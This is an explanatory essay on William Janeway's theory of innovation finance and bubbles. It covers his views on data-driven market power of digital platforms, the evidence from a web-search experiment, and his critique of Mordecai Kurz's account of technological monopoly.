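# William Janeway on the market power of digital platforms and concentration in AI

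## William Janeway and his theory of innovation

William H. Janeway is an American economist and venture capitalist who writes about how societies pay for new technology before anyone knows what it is worth. He spent most of his career investing in software companies and now teaches economics at the University of Cambridge. His best-known work is *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2018), the revised edition of a book Cambridge University Press first published in 2012. His later essays apply the book's theory to the large digital platforms and to artificial intelligence, and they are hard to follow without knowing that theory.

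### Career and interests

Janeway earned his doctorate at Cambridge and left academia for Wall Street at the start of the 1970s. In 1988 he joined Warburg Pincus, a private equity firm, where he built the information technology practice. He ran it for 15 years, according to Pembroke College's *Dr William (Bill) Janeway*. Cambridge in America's *William H. Janeway, Hon. CBE* names BEA Systems and VERITAS Software as his leading investments. Both companies sold software to large organisations, and Warburg Pincus sold most of its BEA stake during the stock-market bubble of the late 1990s. Janeway returned to academic economics around 2008 and has since co-founded the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a New York think tank, and founded the Janeway Institute for Economics at Cambridge. He also chairs the board of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American research organisation.

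His current business ties are relevant to interpreting his views. SSRC's *Our People*, the most up-to-date of his biographies, lists him as a Special Limited Partner of Warburg Pincus and a director of O'Reilly Media, the technology publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. Warburg Pincus' *Bill Janeway* also lists him as a director of Magnet Systems, but he has probably left that board, since the profile seems out of date and still describes him as an ordinary director of the SSRC. Tim O'Reilly and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google, both endorsed the 2018 edition of the book.

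Janeway made his living from technology speculation and argues that it can be good for society, which is a reason to check his history against other people's. However, he has also published findings unfavourable to venture capital. In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, a Carnegie Council lecture with the same title as his book, Janeway (2013) described a study of a better-than-average sample of venture funds. For each fund, he and his colleagues calculated what investors would have earned by moving the same amounts into and out of the NASDAQ stock index on the same dates. The median fund had done exactly as well as the index. Since 2001, he added, American venture capitalists had done worse than the index.

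### The three-player game

Janeway calls his theory the three-player game. The players are the state, the market economy and "financial capitalism", and he gives each a working definition in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*. The state is whichever political body has enough coercive authority to set the rules for the other players. The market economy is the set of institutions through which people produce and exchange goods, and at its best it is regular and predictable. Financial capitalism is the business of people with ready money who look for breaks in that routine, such as a new trade route or a new machine, and try to profit from them.

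The game needs all of them because the returns on some investments are uncertain. A company that builds a second shoe factory can estimate what it will earn, but nobody could do that for the canals, the railways or the internet, because their value depended on uses that people discovered only after the networks existed. Janeway follows John Maynard Keynes, who held that some future events have no calculable probability. Investors who require a sound forecast will never fund such networks, so the money has to come from those who don't. In *The Necessity of Bubbles*, Janeway (2022) identifies two sources in the historical record: states pursuing defence or national development, and financial speculation.

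The sequence begins with research, most of which leads nowhere. For much of the twentieth century, the great industrial monopolies paid for a good deal of it. AT&T had a legal monopoly on American telephone service and funded Bell Labs out of profits that competition would otherwise have reduced. The Justice Department allowed AT&T to use the results only in communications, so Bell's work in digital electronics became, in Janeway's telling, a reservoir for the young computer industry. In this case market power paid for the science, and a regulator made sure that others could use it. When the monopolies lost their protected positions to competition or deregulation, they also lost the surplus that had paid for their laboratories. By then the federal government had taken on the job of funding research.

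The standard economic argument for public research funding is that markets supply too little research, so the state should make up the shortfall. Janeway accepts this argument but thinks it has never been enough to persuade governments to spend at scale. In his view, they have done so only for causes that nobody subjects to a cost-benefit test, such as national development, national security and the conquest of disease. His most frequent example is the US Department of Defense, which paid for research into silicon, software and computer networks and also bought the early products, allowing manufacturers to gain experience and bring their costs down. In his 2021 essay *Productive Bubbles*, Janeway concludes from this that young companies with unproven technology need purchase contracts, renewable if they perform, and that the Obama administration made a mistake when it offered a handful of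 green-energy firms loan guarantees instead. One of them, the solar panel maker Solyndra, later filed for bankruptcy.

Speculators help fund the next stage, deployment, which means building the network at full size. In a bubble, people buy shares because they expect to resell them for more, and the price loses its connection to any cash the company earns or is likely to earn. A speculator can therefore make money on a project that fails. Most of the people holding the shares at the end lose money, but a bubble can fund railway lines or fibre-optic cable years before a prudent lender would.

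Once the network exists, firms in the market economy look for profitable uses for it by trial and error, or as Janeway likes to put it, trial and error and error. Most of them fail. In the 2013 lecture he said that it takes 100 companies like Pets.com, which failed in the dot-com crash, to find one Amazon. He regards these failures as part of the search, and he tells economists who would like to avoid them that "efficiency is the enemy of innovation." When the bubble bursts, the state also has to keep the ordinary economy running.

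Digital technology fits this sequence very well. In *The Digital Revolution and the State*, a 2018 talk, Janeway traced stored-program computers, silicon processing, software engineering and the internet to American state sponsorship, and said the bubble of 1998–2000 sped up both the building of the infrastructure and the search for uses. Venture capital figures give him some support. He told the Carnegie Council that since 1980, 80 percent of venture money had gone into information technology and biomedicine, the two sectors where the federal government had already spent tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He doesn't think this is a coincidence. It might partly be one, since a software company is cheap to start whoever paid for the underlying science. But his comparison with plastics supports his view, because General Electric and DuPont needed tens of billions of dollars and 30 years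 to turn polymer science into everyday products, longer than any venture fund can wait.

Older technologies fit the game less neatly. Parliament gave British railway companies legal privileges, letting them take land in return for fair compensation and limiting what their investors could lose, but the railways did not begin in a state laboratory. The American interstate highways had no speculators, since the government planned, built and paid for them. Janeway uses both examples himself. The game is better understood as a list of who can pay when nobody can forecast a return than as a rule about who acts first.

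In the book's introduction, Janeway also describes how this can go wrong, when firms that have grown rich use the political process to protect their position. Following Adam Smith, he argues that everyone who faces competition tries to escape it, and that those who can will innovate their way to dominance and collect what economists call rents, the profits a company earns by escaping competition.

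### Productive bubbles

Most bubbles build nothing of value. Investors have bid up tulip bulbs, gold mines, beach houses and the debts of countries they knew nothing about. Janeway (2025), in *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, uses two questions to distinguish these from productive bubbles, which leave useful infrastructure behind after their investors have lost their money. The first, which he calls the focus of a bubble, is what investors are betting on and whether it could make the economy more productive if someone built it at scale. The second, the locus, is whether the speculation is mainly in shares or in credit, which helps determine how much damage the crash will do.

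Janeway usually contrasts the last two great American bubbles. In the late 1990s, investors bet on the physical and logical infrastructure of the internet and on a first wave of companies trying to sell things over it. Most of the speculation took place in the stock market. Some spilled into junk bonds, the high-interest debt of risky companies, but overall borrowing stayed limited. When prices collapsed, the damage was modest, and conventional monetary policy could contain it. Between 2004 and 2007, investors used credit to bet on real estate, which offered no gain in productivity. The result was the financial crisis of 2008–09 and a public rescue of private losses, led by the Federal Reserve.

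In the 2013 lecture, Janeway classed bubbles in tradable bonds as safe, along with those in shares, so his distinction is not strictly between equity and debt. He considered bubbles dangerous when they spread to the banks, because ordinary firms depend on banks for working credit. He advised regulators to let equity bubbles run but to intervene forcefully once banks start lending customers the money to pay interest on their existing loans. Historians who are less enthusiastic about bubbles agree with him about the danger of involving banks. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, reports the bubble historian William Quinn's view that a bust has limited effects when banks have stayed away, as they did in the 1840s.

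Janeway's boldest historical claim is that the companies that built the foundational infrastructure of railways, electricity and the internet all "went bust". He makes it in the 2025 essay, where he applies his two questions to the AI investment boom. The tracks, grids and fibre stayed in place, and the new economy arrived after a painful delay, led largely by new companies.

Janeway gives examples of long delays. Construction of the first American railroad began in 1828, and mail-order retail, which he considers the railroad's "killer app", began with Montgomery Ward in 1872. Thomas Edison switched on the Pearl Street power station in 1882, but electricity did not transform manufacturing productivity until the 1930s.

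These lags depend heavily on which use one counts. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied the British railway manias in depth, told Harford that the mania of the 1830s eventually paid off for investors who held on. Those railways must have been earning money from traffic long before anyone thought of a mail-order catalogue. Odlyzko's finding is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the builders went bust in every case. Janeway was more careful in 2021, when he wrote that "many" of the railway promotions went bankrupt. This weaker claim is safer, and it is enough for his argument, which requires only that infrastructure can survive even when the people who paid for it lose their money.

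The infrastructure that survives a bubble may not be good. Quinn argues that Britain got a badly designed rail network because it relied on a bubble, while much of Europe relied on central planning, and that the design has caused trouble ever since. Janeway concedes part of this in his book, where he mentions the duplicate routes and destructive competition that followed the mania of the 1840s, but he considers them necessary waste. If other countries built better networks without a mania, though, at least some of the waste was unnecessary. Odlyzko finds it debatable whether the public gained more than investors lost from the railway bubble of the 1860s.

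Harford also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The other 96.3 percent went to everyone else, mostly consumers. At that ratio, investors could lose nearly everything on a new technology and society could still come out well ahead. But the figure is an average over half a century of innovation of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether a particular bubble's benefits exceeded its losses. Electrification is probably Janeway's best example. American generating capacity rose from 13 to 33 million kilowatts in the boom that ended in 1929, and in 1931 Keynes had no doubt that the investment of the preceding years had enormously enriched the world.

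### The economics of networks

The networks in this history share a cost structure that makes competition difficult, and a few terms from economics are needed to describe it.

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a seat on a train that is leaving anyway. Economies of scale exist when the average cost of a unit falls as output rises. Economies of scope exist when one firm can produce several services together for less than it would cost to produce them separately, as when a railway carries passengers and post over the same track. A network effect exists when a service, such as the telephone, becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Janeway sometimes blurs these concepts. In the 2013 lecture, he spoke of the "network economies" of power companies when he was describing economies of scale, although electricity does not become more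 useful to a household when its neighbours use it too.

Market power is a firm's ability to hold prices above cost, or to set terms, without losing its customers to rivals. This definition depends on which cost is meant. Suppose a power company borrows $100 million to build its network and owes $5 million a year in interest. With a million customers, it needs $5 a year from each to pay its lenders. If a rival builds an identical network with the same debt and takes half the customers, each company needs $10 per customer. But if serving one more household costs only ten cents, each company gains by winning that household at any price above ten cents. Competition then pushes the price below $10, and neither company can pay its debts. A firm in this business has to charge more than marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer) to survive, so a price above marginal cost doesn't by itself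 show that customers are being overcharged.

According to Janeway, this is roughly what happened on the American railroads. The banker J.P. Morgan had sold the railroads' bonds to his clients, and he spent the last 30 years of his life trying to stop the railroad owners from ruining one another and his bondholders through price wars. He failed, and the wars ended only when a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, stepped in. Governments gave each electric utility a local or regional monopoly and in exchange limited its prices and rate of return. In an August 2025 essay, excerpted under the title *Ai, Britain's 1846 Railway Mania and Tulips*, Janeway wrote that technological revolutions have often ended in either a regulated monopoly or a stable oligopoly (a market with a few sellers), which he considers difficult to maintain.

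## Why Janeway thinks digital platforms become dominant

A digital platform is a website or app through which a company deals with its users or connects them with one another. Google, Facebook and Amazon cost a great deal to build but can serve one more user for almost nothing, much like railways and power companies. Janeway thinks they also have an advantage the older networks lacked, because they collect data from their users and can use it to improve what they sell.

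### The platforms and the state

Janeway discusses the market monopoly of the "platform superstars" in "The Digital Revolution and the State", a chapter in the 2018 edition of his book. In the book's opening pages, he treats data as a source of value in itself, because machine-learning algorithms (programs that find patterns in examples) improve with more of it. He discusses network effects at IBM as well as at Uber and Airbnb, so they are not unique to the new companies.

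The platforms also change the three-player game. The American state had paid for the underlying technology, but Janeway argued in his Cambridge talk that by 2018 the digital revolution no longer needed state support and had begun to challenge the state's authority. Globalisation and automation were disrupting employment faster than governments could cushion the effects. Uber and Airbnb were attacking the rules of the markets they entered, including labour markets, and political actors were using social media to undermine the processes that give governments their legitimacy. In a later talk, Janeway added that a discredited state would be less able to support the next technological revolution, in green energy, and that China was poised to lead it.

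This charge is very broad, and the platforms are responsible for only part of what it covers. Factories would have moved abroad and automated without Facebook. Janeway's claim about market power is narrower and easier to test. At Cambridge he called machine learning on customer data "a new mode of monopolization", in addition to economies of scale, economies of scope and network effects. Four days later, at Oxford, he explained that more data improves a service, which in turn gives access to more data. But he also warned digital entrepreneurs that economic, regulatory and cultural frictions would slow them down, so he did not think good technology was enough to take over a market.

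### Four sources of market power

Janeway developed the argument in *Big Tech Is Watching – and Being Watched*, a March 2019 essay for Project Syndicate that reviews books by Shoshana Zuboff and Roger McNamee. He lists data as a fourth source of market power, "separate and distinct" from the other three.

Platform businesses have familiar sources of market power. A search engine has economies of scale because it has to index the web whether it answers a thousand queries a day or a billion, and economies of scope because its owner can run email, maps and video from the same data centres. Network effects matter most for services that connect people. In a network of 50 users, each user can contact 49 others, which makes 1,225 possible pairs when each pair is counted once. With 100 users there are 4,950 pairs, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections. Engineers use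 this relationship to justify Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its size.

The rule is an exaggeration, because most pairs of users will never want to speak to each other. But a newcomer who can join only one of these networks will usually choose the larger one, making it more attractive to the next person.

Telephone companies also benefited from network effects, which Janeway thinks drove concentration in their industry. But they had no commercial use for the conversations and could not have used them to make later calls better. Janeway writes that nobody except the intelligence and security services really cared what people said on the telephone. Google and Facebook can use both the content of what people do and metadata about its context, such as when and where someone ran a search.

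This is arguably not a separate fourth source. It could be called an indirect network effect, since more users produce more data and the data improves the service for everyone, or an economy of scale in data. Werbach (2020) sides with Janeway, arguing that this "feedback effect" goes beyond traditional economies of scale and scope because additional data also produces better machine-learning models. The label matters less than whether connecting rival services would remove the advantage. If two telephone companies connect their networks, the smaller one's customers can reach everybody and its disadvantage mostly disappears, but two search engines that exchanged messages in the same way would each still have only their own records.

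### The data feedback loop

In the Project Syndicate essay, Janeway describes a feedback loop. More data improves a platform's algorithms, and better algorithms improve the service for users and for advertisers, whom he calls the real customers. Better service increases the platform's market share, which brings in more data.

Suppose someone searches for "jaguar speed", ignores the results about cars and clicks on one about the animal. The search engine records the click. After a few thousand similar searches, it can put results about the animal first, and the next person finds the answer sooner. The same records help an advertiser decide whether to show someone an advertisement for a safari or a sports car. Janeway regards advertising as the least revolutionary part of the business, since radio stations adopted the same model in 1922. Unlike a radio station, though, a digital platform can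 choose the audience for each advertisement and record how people respond.

The last link in the loop is almost automatic, but the others can be weak or strong. If 10 percent more data improves a service enough to attract 2 percent more users, and those users bring 2 percent more data, the next round adds only 0.4 percent and the one after that 0.08 percent. The leader ends up with about 12.5 percent more data than at the start, only slightly more than the initial 10 percent. If the first 10 percent had attracted 12 percent more users instead, each round would have been larger than the last, and the leader would have pulled away from its rivals until there were no more customers to win. Janeway describes the direction of the loop but does not estimate its strength, which determines whether the leader gains a modest advantage or a monopoly.

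The first link should weaken as a platform grows, because each additional record improves an estimate less than the one before. If 2 percent of people click on a certain advertisement, a platform's estimate of that rate after 100 viewings has a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. The error falls to 0.14 points after 10,000 viewings and 0.014 after a million. The first hundredfold increase makes the estimate usable, but the second will change very few decisions. However, many searches are rare, and even a large company may have so few records of them that more data would still improve its estimates considerably.

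### Zuboff, McNamee and the power to predict

Zuboff, a professor emeritus at Harvard, makes a more ambitious claim about data in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. When people search or talk to their friends online, they leave behind more information than the company needs to provide the service. Zuboff calls this "behavioral surplus". The company takes it, usually without users noticing, uses it to predict what they will do, and sells the predictions to advertisers. This gives the company a reason to collect ever more kinds of data, and also to influence behaviour, since people are easier to predict when someone is steering them. Mazzucato (2019), an economist who borrows Zuboff's term, argues that platforms often already know our preferences better than we do.

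Zuboff explains the companies' conduct by their business model. She argues that the harms come from choices made for profit and that the same technology could have served other purposes, a point Janeway considers sound. He also likes her comparison with the work of Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who described how land and labour became commodities. In Zuboff's account, Google and Facebook have turned activities that used to lie outside the market into commodities too.

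Janeway's main objection to Zuboff's argument draws on the idea of uncertainty that underlies his theory of investment. He writes that she denies the platforms' triumph was inevitable, yet assumes they will achieve near-perfect prediction of human behaviour. In the Project Syndicate essay he accuses her of ignoring uncertainty, although it has been a central theme for economists as different as Keynes, Frank Knight and Friedrich Hayek. He also uses the investor George Soros's argument about "reflexivity", in which people's actions influence other people's decisions, and those decisions then change the actions. For example, a shop that can predict a rush for umbrellas may raise the price, and customers who expect this will buy early.

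He also thinks she believes the industry's advertising. His example is Watson, an AI system that IBM promoted for medical use and that repeatedly failed in clinical settings at prestigious hospitals. This was a fair warning in 2019 about one company's claims, but it is weak evidence about machine learning in general, which has improved enormously since. The point about reflexivity holds up better, because people still react to a model's predictions when the model becomes more accurate.

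Some of his criticism seems unfair. He says that Zuboff endorses the view of Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, that social phenomena are just aggregations of many small transactions between individuals. But in her book, Zuboff treats Pentland as a theorist of the kind of society she warns against.

A platform can make a lot of money from poor predictions. If one in 100 people who see an ordinary advertisement buys the product, and targeting raises this to 1.5, the platform is still wrong about more than 98 of every 100 people it selects. But the advertiser gets 50% more sales from the same number of views and will pay more for them. Janeway himself calls digital advertising "radically more efficient" than what came before. His objection therefore weakens Zuboff's claims about control over behaviour much more than the claim that data is profitable. If it also refuted the second claim,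 it would undermine his own loop, which requires algorithms that improve with data.

Janeway prefers McNamee's *Zucked*, mostly because McNamee saw the events firsthand. McNamee is a venture capitalist who invested early in Facebook and mentored its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. In the autumn of 2016 he took his concerns privately to Zuckerberg and to Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, and he went public after months without a constructive response. The book traces step by step how Facebook went from targeting its users to manipulating them, including its revenue-driven decision to give outside firms near-open access to user data. McNamee describes what particular people did rather than offering a theory of a new capitalism, as Zuboff does. He also looks to antitrust law for a remedy, while Zuboff mainly asks individuals to resist.

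Two of McNamee's points bear on market power, although he is writing about harm rather than about why Facebook has so few rivals. One comes from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, who explained to him how users unwittingly train the algorithms that isolate them in "filter bubbles" of agreeable information. Janeway repeats, without testing it, the claim that these bubbles are far more powerful than watching a single partisan television channel. If the basic mechanism works, the service fits a person better the longer they use it, and a new service would have to start from nothing. This feedback loop operates within each person's account, so it could keep users in place even on a fairly small platform.

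The other is that a free service can still become a worse deal for its users. They provide data in exchange for the service, so the deal worsens if that data becomes more valuable while the service stays the same. If users stay anyway, the company has market power, even though it charges them nothing.

### A test in web search

Web search is a good test of whether data alone can make a company dominant, because it has almost no direct network effect. People don't get better results merely because their friends use the same search engine. Google had 92 percent of global web search in 2023.

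To find out why Google dominates web search, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with about 2,500 people for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, according to Windows Central. Allcott and colleagues' 2024 *Pre-Analysis Plan* describes the argument they wanted to examine. Competition authorities blamed Google's dominance partly on defaults, the search engines that browsers and phones use unless their owners change the setting. On this view, defaults bring Google more users, whose data lets it improve its results, which makes the defaults harder to overcome.

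The researchers asked some Google users to choose a search engine and made it easy to switch. Bing, Microsoft's rival engine, gained only 1.1 percentage points. The trouble of changing a setting therefore explains very little of Google's share.

Other Google users were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that 58 percent accepted and 33 percent of those kept using Bing after the payments ended. About 19 percent of everyone offered the money therefore stayed with Bing, a far larger effect than simply giving users a choice. Many of those who stayed said they had got used to Bing or found it better than they expected.

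The researchers changed the default to Bing for another group, and many of these users did not change it back. According to the researchers, quoted in Search Engine Journal, some users came to think better of Bing after trying it, while others may still have preferred Google but never got around to switching.

The researchers used these results to model what people would choose if they had accurate beliefs about quality and paid attention to the decision. Bing's share would rise by 15 percentage points, and consumers would each gain the equivalent of $6 per year. In a January 2026 version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing these obstacles would double Bing's share. Google would remain well ahead in either case. The researchers write in ProMarket that Google does offer higher quality, but that consumers overestimate the difference.

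They separately used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much more relevant Bing's results would become with additional data. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, or how often people click on the results they see, from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. The researchers concluded that sharing Google's data with Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares.

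This is a serious problem for Janeway's account of search. The links from data to better service and from better service to market share both look weak, while habit, inattention and mistaken beliefs, none of which is among his four sources, seem to explain much of Google's market share. But Bing already has a lot of data. A new company with almost none might gain much more from Google's records, so the loop could still protect both Google and Bing from newcomers. The test also measured the relevance of search results, while half of Janeway's second link concerns advertisers. More data might hardly improve a platform's answers but still help it learn which advertisements to sell. The experiment does not rule this out, and it cannot show how much data helped Google 20 years earlier, when it was smaller.

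### Whether the winner takes everything

Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes the more general assumption that platform markets naturally end up with one seller. In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), he argues that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google are not "winner-take-all" firms in this sense, and that lasting competition is possible in most parts of their business. He thinks a platform that wants to become or remain dominant has to offer something better or use exclusionary practices, such as contracts that keep rivals out.

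His argument depends partly on how people use platforms. Many people "multi-home", or use several competing services at once, as drivers do when they work for both Uber and Lyft. Products also differ, so a small dating site for one religion or age group can survive beside a huge general one. Competing networks can also become interoperable, as telephone and email networks are. In the earlier example, the separate networks of 50 and 100 users contain 6,175 possible pairs in total. Connecting them adds 5,000 more and lets a newcomer reach all 150 people by joining either network, so the network effect grows but no longer favours the bigger company.

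Hovenkamp also objects to treating the four companies as one problem. They sell different things, have different suppliers, and are alike mainly in their size, which is not the same as market power. Their market shares can also mislead. Counting digital advertising as a separate market wrongly implies that it doesn't compete with newspapers or television, while counting all advertising together wrongly implies that advertisers see no difference between them. He prefers to measure directly how customers respond to a change in price, which is easier on platforms because nearly every transaction leaves a record.

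Janeway could reasonably reply that his Project Syndicate essay says the data loop drives concentration, which is a weaker claim than that one firm takes the whole market. His fourth source also persists under some of the conditions that Hovenkamp relies on. Someone who uses both Google and Bing gives each of them only the searches made there, so the company with more searches keeps its lead in data. Connecting two networks does not combine their records either. Hovenkamp seems to recognise this, since he proposes that courts might order companies to pool valuable information as well as to interoperate. Pooling would achieve little if the information gave nobody an advantage.

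But the reply depends on evidence that data is very valuable, and in search the best available experiment suggests that it is less valuable than Janeway supposed. For Facebook, the ordinary network effect is probably the better explanation, since people join to reach friends who are already there. Janeway also mentions acquisitions, a cause unrelated to algorithms. Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google bought YouTube, before they could become stronger competitors. Facebook and Google would have had less reason to buy these companies if their own lead in data had sustained itself.

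## How lasting technological monopoly is and what competition policy can do

Buying a potential competitor is one of several ways a dominant company can use its profits to stay dominant. Mordecai Kurz, an emeritus professor of economics at Stanford, builds a general theory on this idea in *The Market Power of Technology* (2023). He argues that innovation creates market power as well as growth. He defines technological market power as lawful market power that begins with an innovation and that the innovator then entrenches with the profits. In an April 2024 review of the book, Janeway agreed with much of the diagnosis but thought some of the history did not fit the theory, and he doubted that American politics would allow Kurz's proposed remedies.

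### Kurz's theory

In an ordinary market, high profits attract competitors. If a town's only bakery charges far more than its costs, someone can open another and charge a little less, and more bakers will follow until the unusual profits are gone. Kurz (2023) points out in *Market Power Is Permanent, and Technological Competition Does Not Remove It* that a challenger to a technology company can't compete by selling the same product, because patents and trade secrets prevent it from copying that product. It has to invent a better one. Usually only one or two firms succeed, and each can charge well above marginal cost in its part of the market. Apple sold 22 percent of smartphones in 2021 but took about 44 percent of the revenue, so the average iPhone cost nearly three times as much as the average rival phone.

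Patents expire and secrets leak, so the company's advantage would fade if it did nothing, but Kurz describes four ways the company preserves it. It keeps updating the product and patenting the updates, until a rival has to get around a pyramid of connected patents. It ties its products together, as Microsoft did when it bundled its web browser with Windows. It buys other companies. Microsoft bought 237 between 1987 and 2020, and Google bought 236 between 2001 and 2020. The founders of a promising start-up usually prefer to sell, since they can become rich at once instead of risking everything in a long fight. The company also spends some of its profits on lobbying and campaign donations, which help it fend off laws that might restrain it.

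Kurz's favourite example is General Electric, which began in 1892 with patents on the light bulb and on electricity generation. Its rival Westinghouse had bought Nikola Tesla's patents on the alternating current motor, and alternating current turned out to be the better system. The two companies agreed to share their patents, though Westinghouse could have tried to destroy General Electric, and according to Kurz they jointly monopolised the market for half a century. He concludes that competition will not reliably end technological market power and that public policy is the only effective check.

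Kurz writes that this power "should be measured not in years but in centuries", but his own figures are less clear. He estimates what he calls monopoly wealth, the part of a company's stock-market value that comes from the monopoly profits investors expect. In 2019, American firms more than a century old accounted for 24.9 percent of it, while firms founded after 1973 accounted for 48.2 percent. Kurz replies that when a newcomer displaces an old monopolist, the economy still has a monopolist. That may be true, but it could be true even if no company stayed dominant for more than 20 years. A court deciding whether to break up Google would want to know how long Google's own dominance is likely to last.

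One of his examples has also become less convincing. In 2023 he wrote that Microsoft had nullified the threat from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by entering a $13 billion joint venture with it, but Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report.

### Janeway's objections

Janeway first objects to how Kurz measures market power. Kurz uses the share of corporate income left after paying workers and the owners of capital. Suppose a company has an income of $100 million, pays $60 million in wages, and owns buildings and equipment worth $300 million. If investors could earn 5 percent elsewhere, capital's share is $15 million, and Kurz would count the remaining $25 million as monopoly profit. In his March 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, he puts the actual share at about 25 percent of American corporate income in recent decades, compared with 31 percent at its peak in the Gilded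 Age of the late nineteenth century.

In *Is Techno-Monopoly Inevitable?*, Janeway notes that Kurz treats everything research produces, including patents and software, as both a source and a consequence of market power. This treatment greatly affects the calculation. If the company in the example had also spent $200 million on research and software, and investors needed the same 5 percent on that money, $10 million of its "monopoly profit" would be an ordinary return, and its monopoly share would fall from 25 to 15 percent.

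Janeway's main historical complaint about Kurz's account concerns the 1930s. Kurz estimates that the monopoly share fell from 1901 to 1933, rose until about 1953, fell again until 1981 and then rose. He credits the declines to the Progressive reforms and the New Deal, and blames free-market policy for the increase since 1981. But by his estimates, market power started rising in the year Franklin Roosevelt took office and kept rising throughout the New Deal. Reported corporate profits don't show a steady rise. They were negative from 1931 to 1933, recovered from 1934 to 1937 and fell sharply again in 1938.

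Kurz's explanation is the National Recovery Administration, which Roosevelt set up in 1933. Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024) describes the law behind it as meant to help firms in an industry coordinate their prices. Janeway answers that the agency never fully got going and that the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. It could therefore have operated for only two of the 20 years. He is more impressed by Kurz's suggestion that only the most efficient firms survived the Depression and that they then benefited from the electrification of factories. Kurz also says the government suspended its restraints on market power during the Second World War, which might explain the 1940s.

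Some of the increase after 1933 was probably recovery from terrible losses. But the argument about efficient survivors is a bigger problem for Kurz than Janeway suggests. If the profit share can rise because weak firms close and factories get better machines, the rise since 1981 could have similar causes, and the series alone cannot show that policy was responsible. Kurz also has to credit the New Deal policies with a decline that started 20 years after they began.

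Janeway thinks Kurz neglects the financial side of incumbents' behavior. Kurz does say that incumbents keep profits in reserve to fight rivals and will overpay for a start-up that threatens them. But whether the start-up sells depends partly on how much money it can raise, and in Janeway's theory investors in a bubble give young companies far more than prudent investors would. General Electric also shows why an incumbent's finances matter. Its lending arm needed federal guarantees in the 2008 crisis, and the company finished splitting itself into three, without an antitrust court ordering it to, on 2 April 2024, three days before Janeway's review appeared.

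Janeway also thinks Kurz oversimplifies the conflict between rewarding innovators and restraining them. If a new drug costs $100 million to develop and has a one in ten chance of working, investors need a success to bring in $1 billion just to break even on average. Once the drug succeeds, the $1 billion looks like an outrageous return on $100 million, and a tax that took half of it would stop the next project. But the same money can pay for lobbyists and acquisitions. Janeway adds that Kurz lumps all research and innovation together. This seems partly unfair, because Kurz does distinguish between an invention and the later patents that protect it. He would shorten the life of secondary patents, which build on an earlier patent.

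Finally, Janeway says Kurz is attacking a version of Joseph Schumpeter's theory that Schumpeter and his successors abandoned long ago. Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new products and firms destroy old ones. Kurz takes this to mean that competition eventually removes market power. In *The Ecology of Innovation*, an earlier review of work by the economist Philippe Aghion and others, Janeway explained the modern version, in which firms invest in research because the winner becomes a monopolist. Close competition encourages them to innovate, but rivals may give up if the leader gets too far ahead, so the theory gives antitrust enforcement an important role. Kurz's point that a new monopolist replaces the old one is therefore part of the theory he is attacking, though he could still be right that replacement happens too rarely.

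### Kurz's reforms and their political prospects

In his 2024 essay, Kurz proposes strict limits on buying other firms' technology, higher standards for granting patents, and a tax on monopoly profits. He would make restraining technological market power an explicit goal of antitrust law and consider turning social media companies into regulated utilities. He also wants to make it easier for workers to organise, and to give people who lose their jobs to technology or trade a legal right to assistance.

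That last idea is central to Kurz's next book, *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026), which argues that concentrated private power creates political inequality and could destroy democracy. The book proposes a "restoration-of-livelihood" policy for displaced workers. Firms could still change their technology and their workforce, but the people who lost out would not bear the cost alone. According to *The Trouble with Trillionaires*, a 2026 interview on the Keen On podcast, Kurz now favours a top income tax rate of 65 percent and a corporate rate of 45 percent. In 2024 he had suggested closer to 50 percent for high earners. These taxes would redistribute the gains from market power, but they would not give users more choice in markets such as search. The limits on patents and acquisitions matter most for increasing that choice.

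Janeway doubts that Kurz's reforms are feasible without a "sea change in American politics". The monopolists' influence extends beyond elections and Congress to the courts, where Janeway credits the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, with building the ideological basis for rulings friendly to business. Kurz knows this and himself complains about the Supreme Court, especially its 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which lifted limits on corporate spending in elections. But if his account of the monopolists' political influence is right, his reforms are less likely to be adopted.

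The first Gilded Age ended in reform, so companies cannot always use their money to prevent it. Janeway was more hopeful in 2019, when he wrote in an essay for Project Syndicate that dominant firms, from the railroads to the giant corporations of the New Deal era, had repeatedly provoked a legal and political response, and that the backlash against the technology companies was probably still in its early stages.

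### The consumer welfare standard

In the 2019 essay, Janeway also attributes antitrust law's failure to respond sooner to the consumer welfare standard, the doctrine that antitrust law should act only against harm to consumers, usually measured by price, output or quality. American courts have increasingly followed this standard since the late 1970s. Janeway traces it to the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who trusted markets to correct most monopolies. He objects that under this standard courts must ignore the number and strength of competitors unless the lack of competition leads directly to abuse of consumers.

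Judging mergers by their effect on prices works badly when the service is free. Google bought YouTube in 2006, and Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A regulator looking for higher prices to users would have found none after the Instagram deal, because both Facebook and Instagram were free before and after it. If Instagram had stayed independent, it might have competed by showing fewer advertisements or collecting less data, but a comparison of prices would not measure either.

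Janeway says such acquisitions "have gone unexamined", which is too strong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, investigated the Instagram deal and allowed it. The standard also lets a regulator count lower quality as harm, but it is hard to prove in advance that quality will fall when the company being bought is small and nobody knows what it will become.

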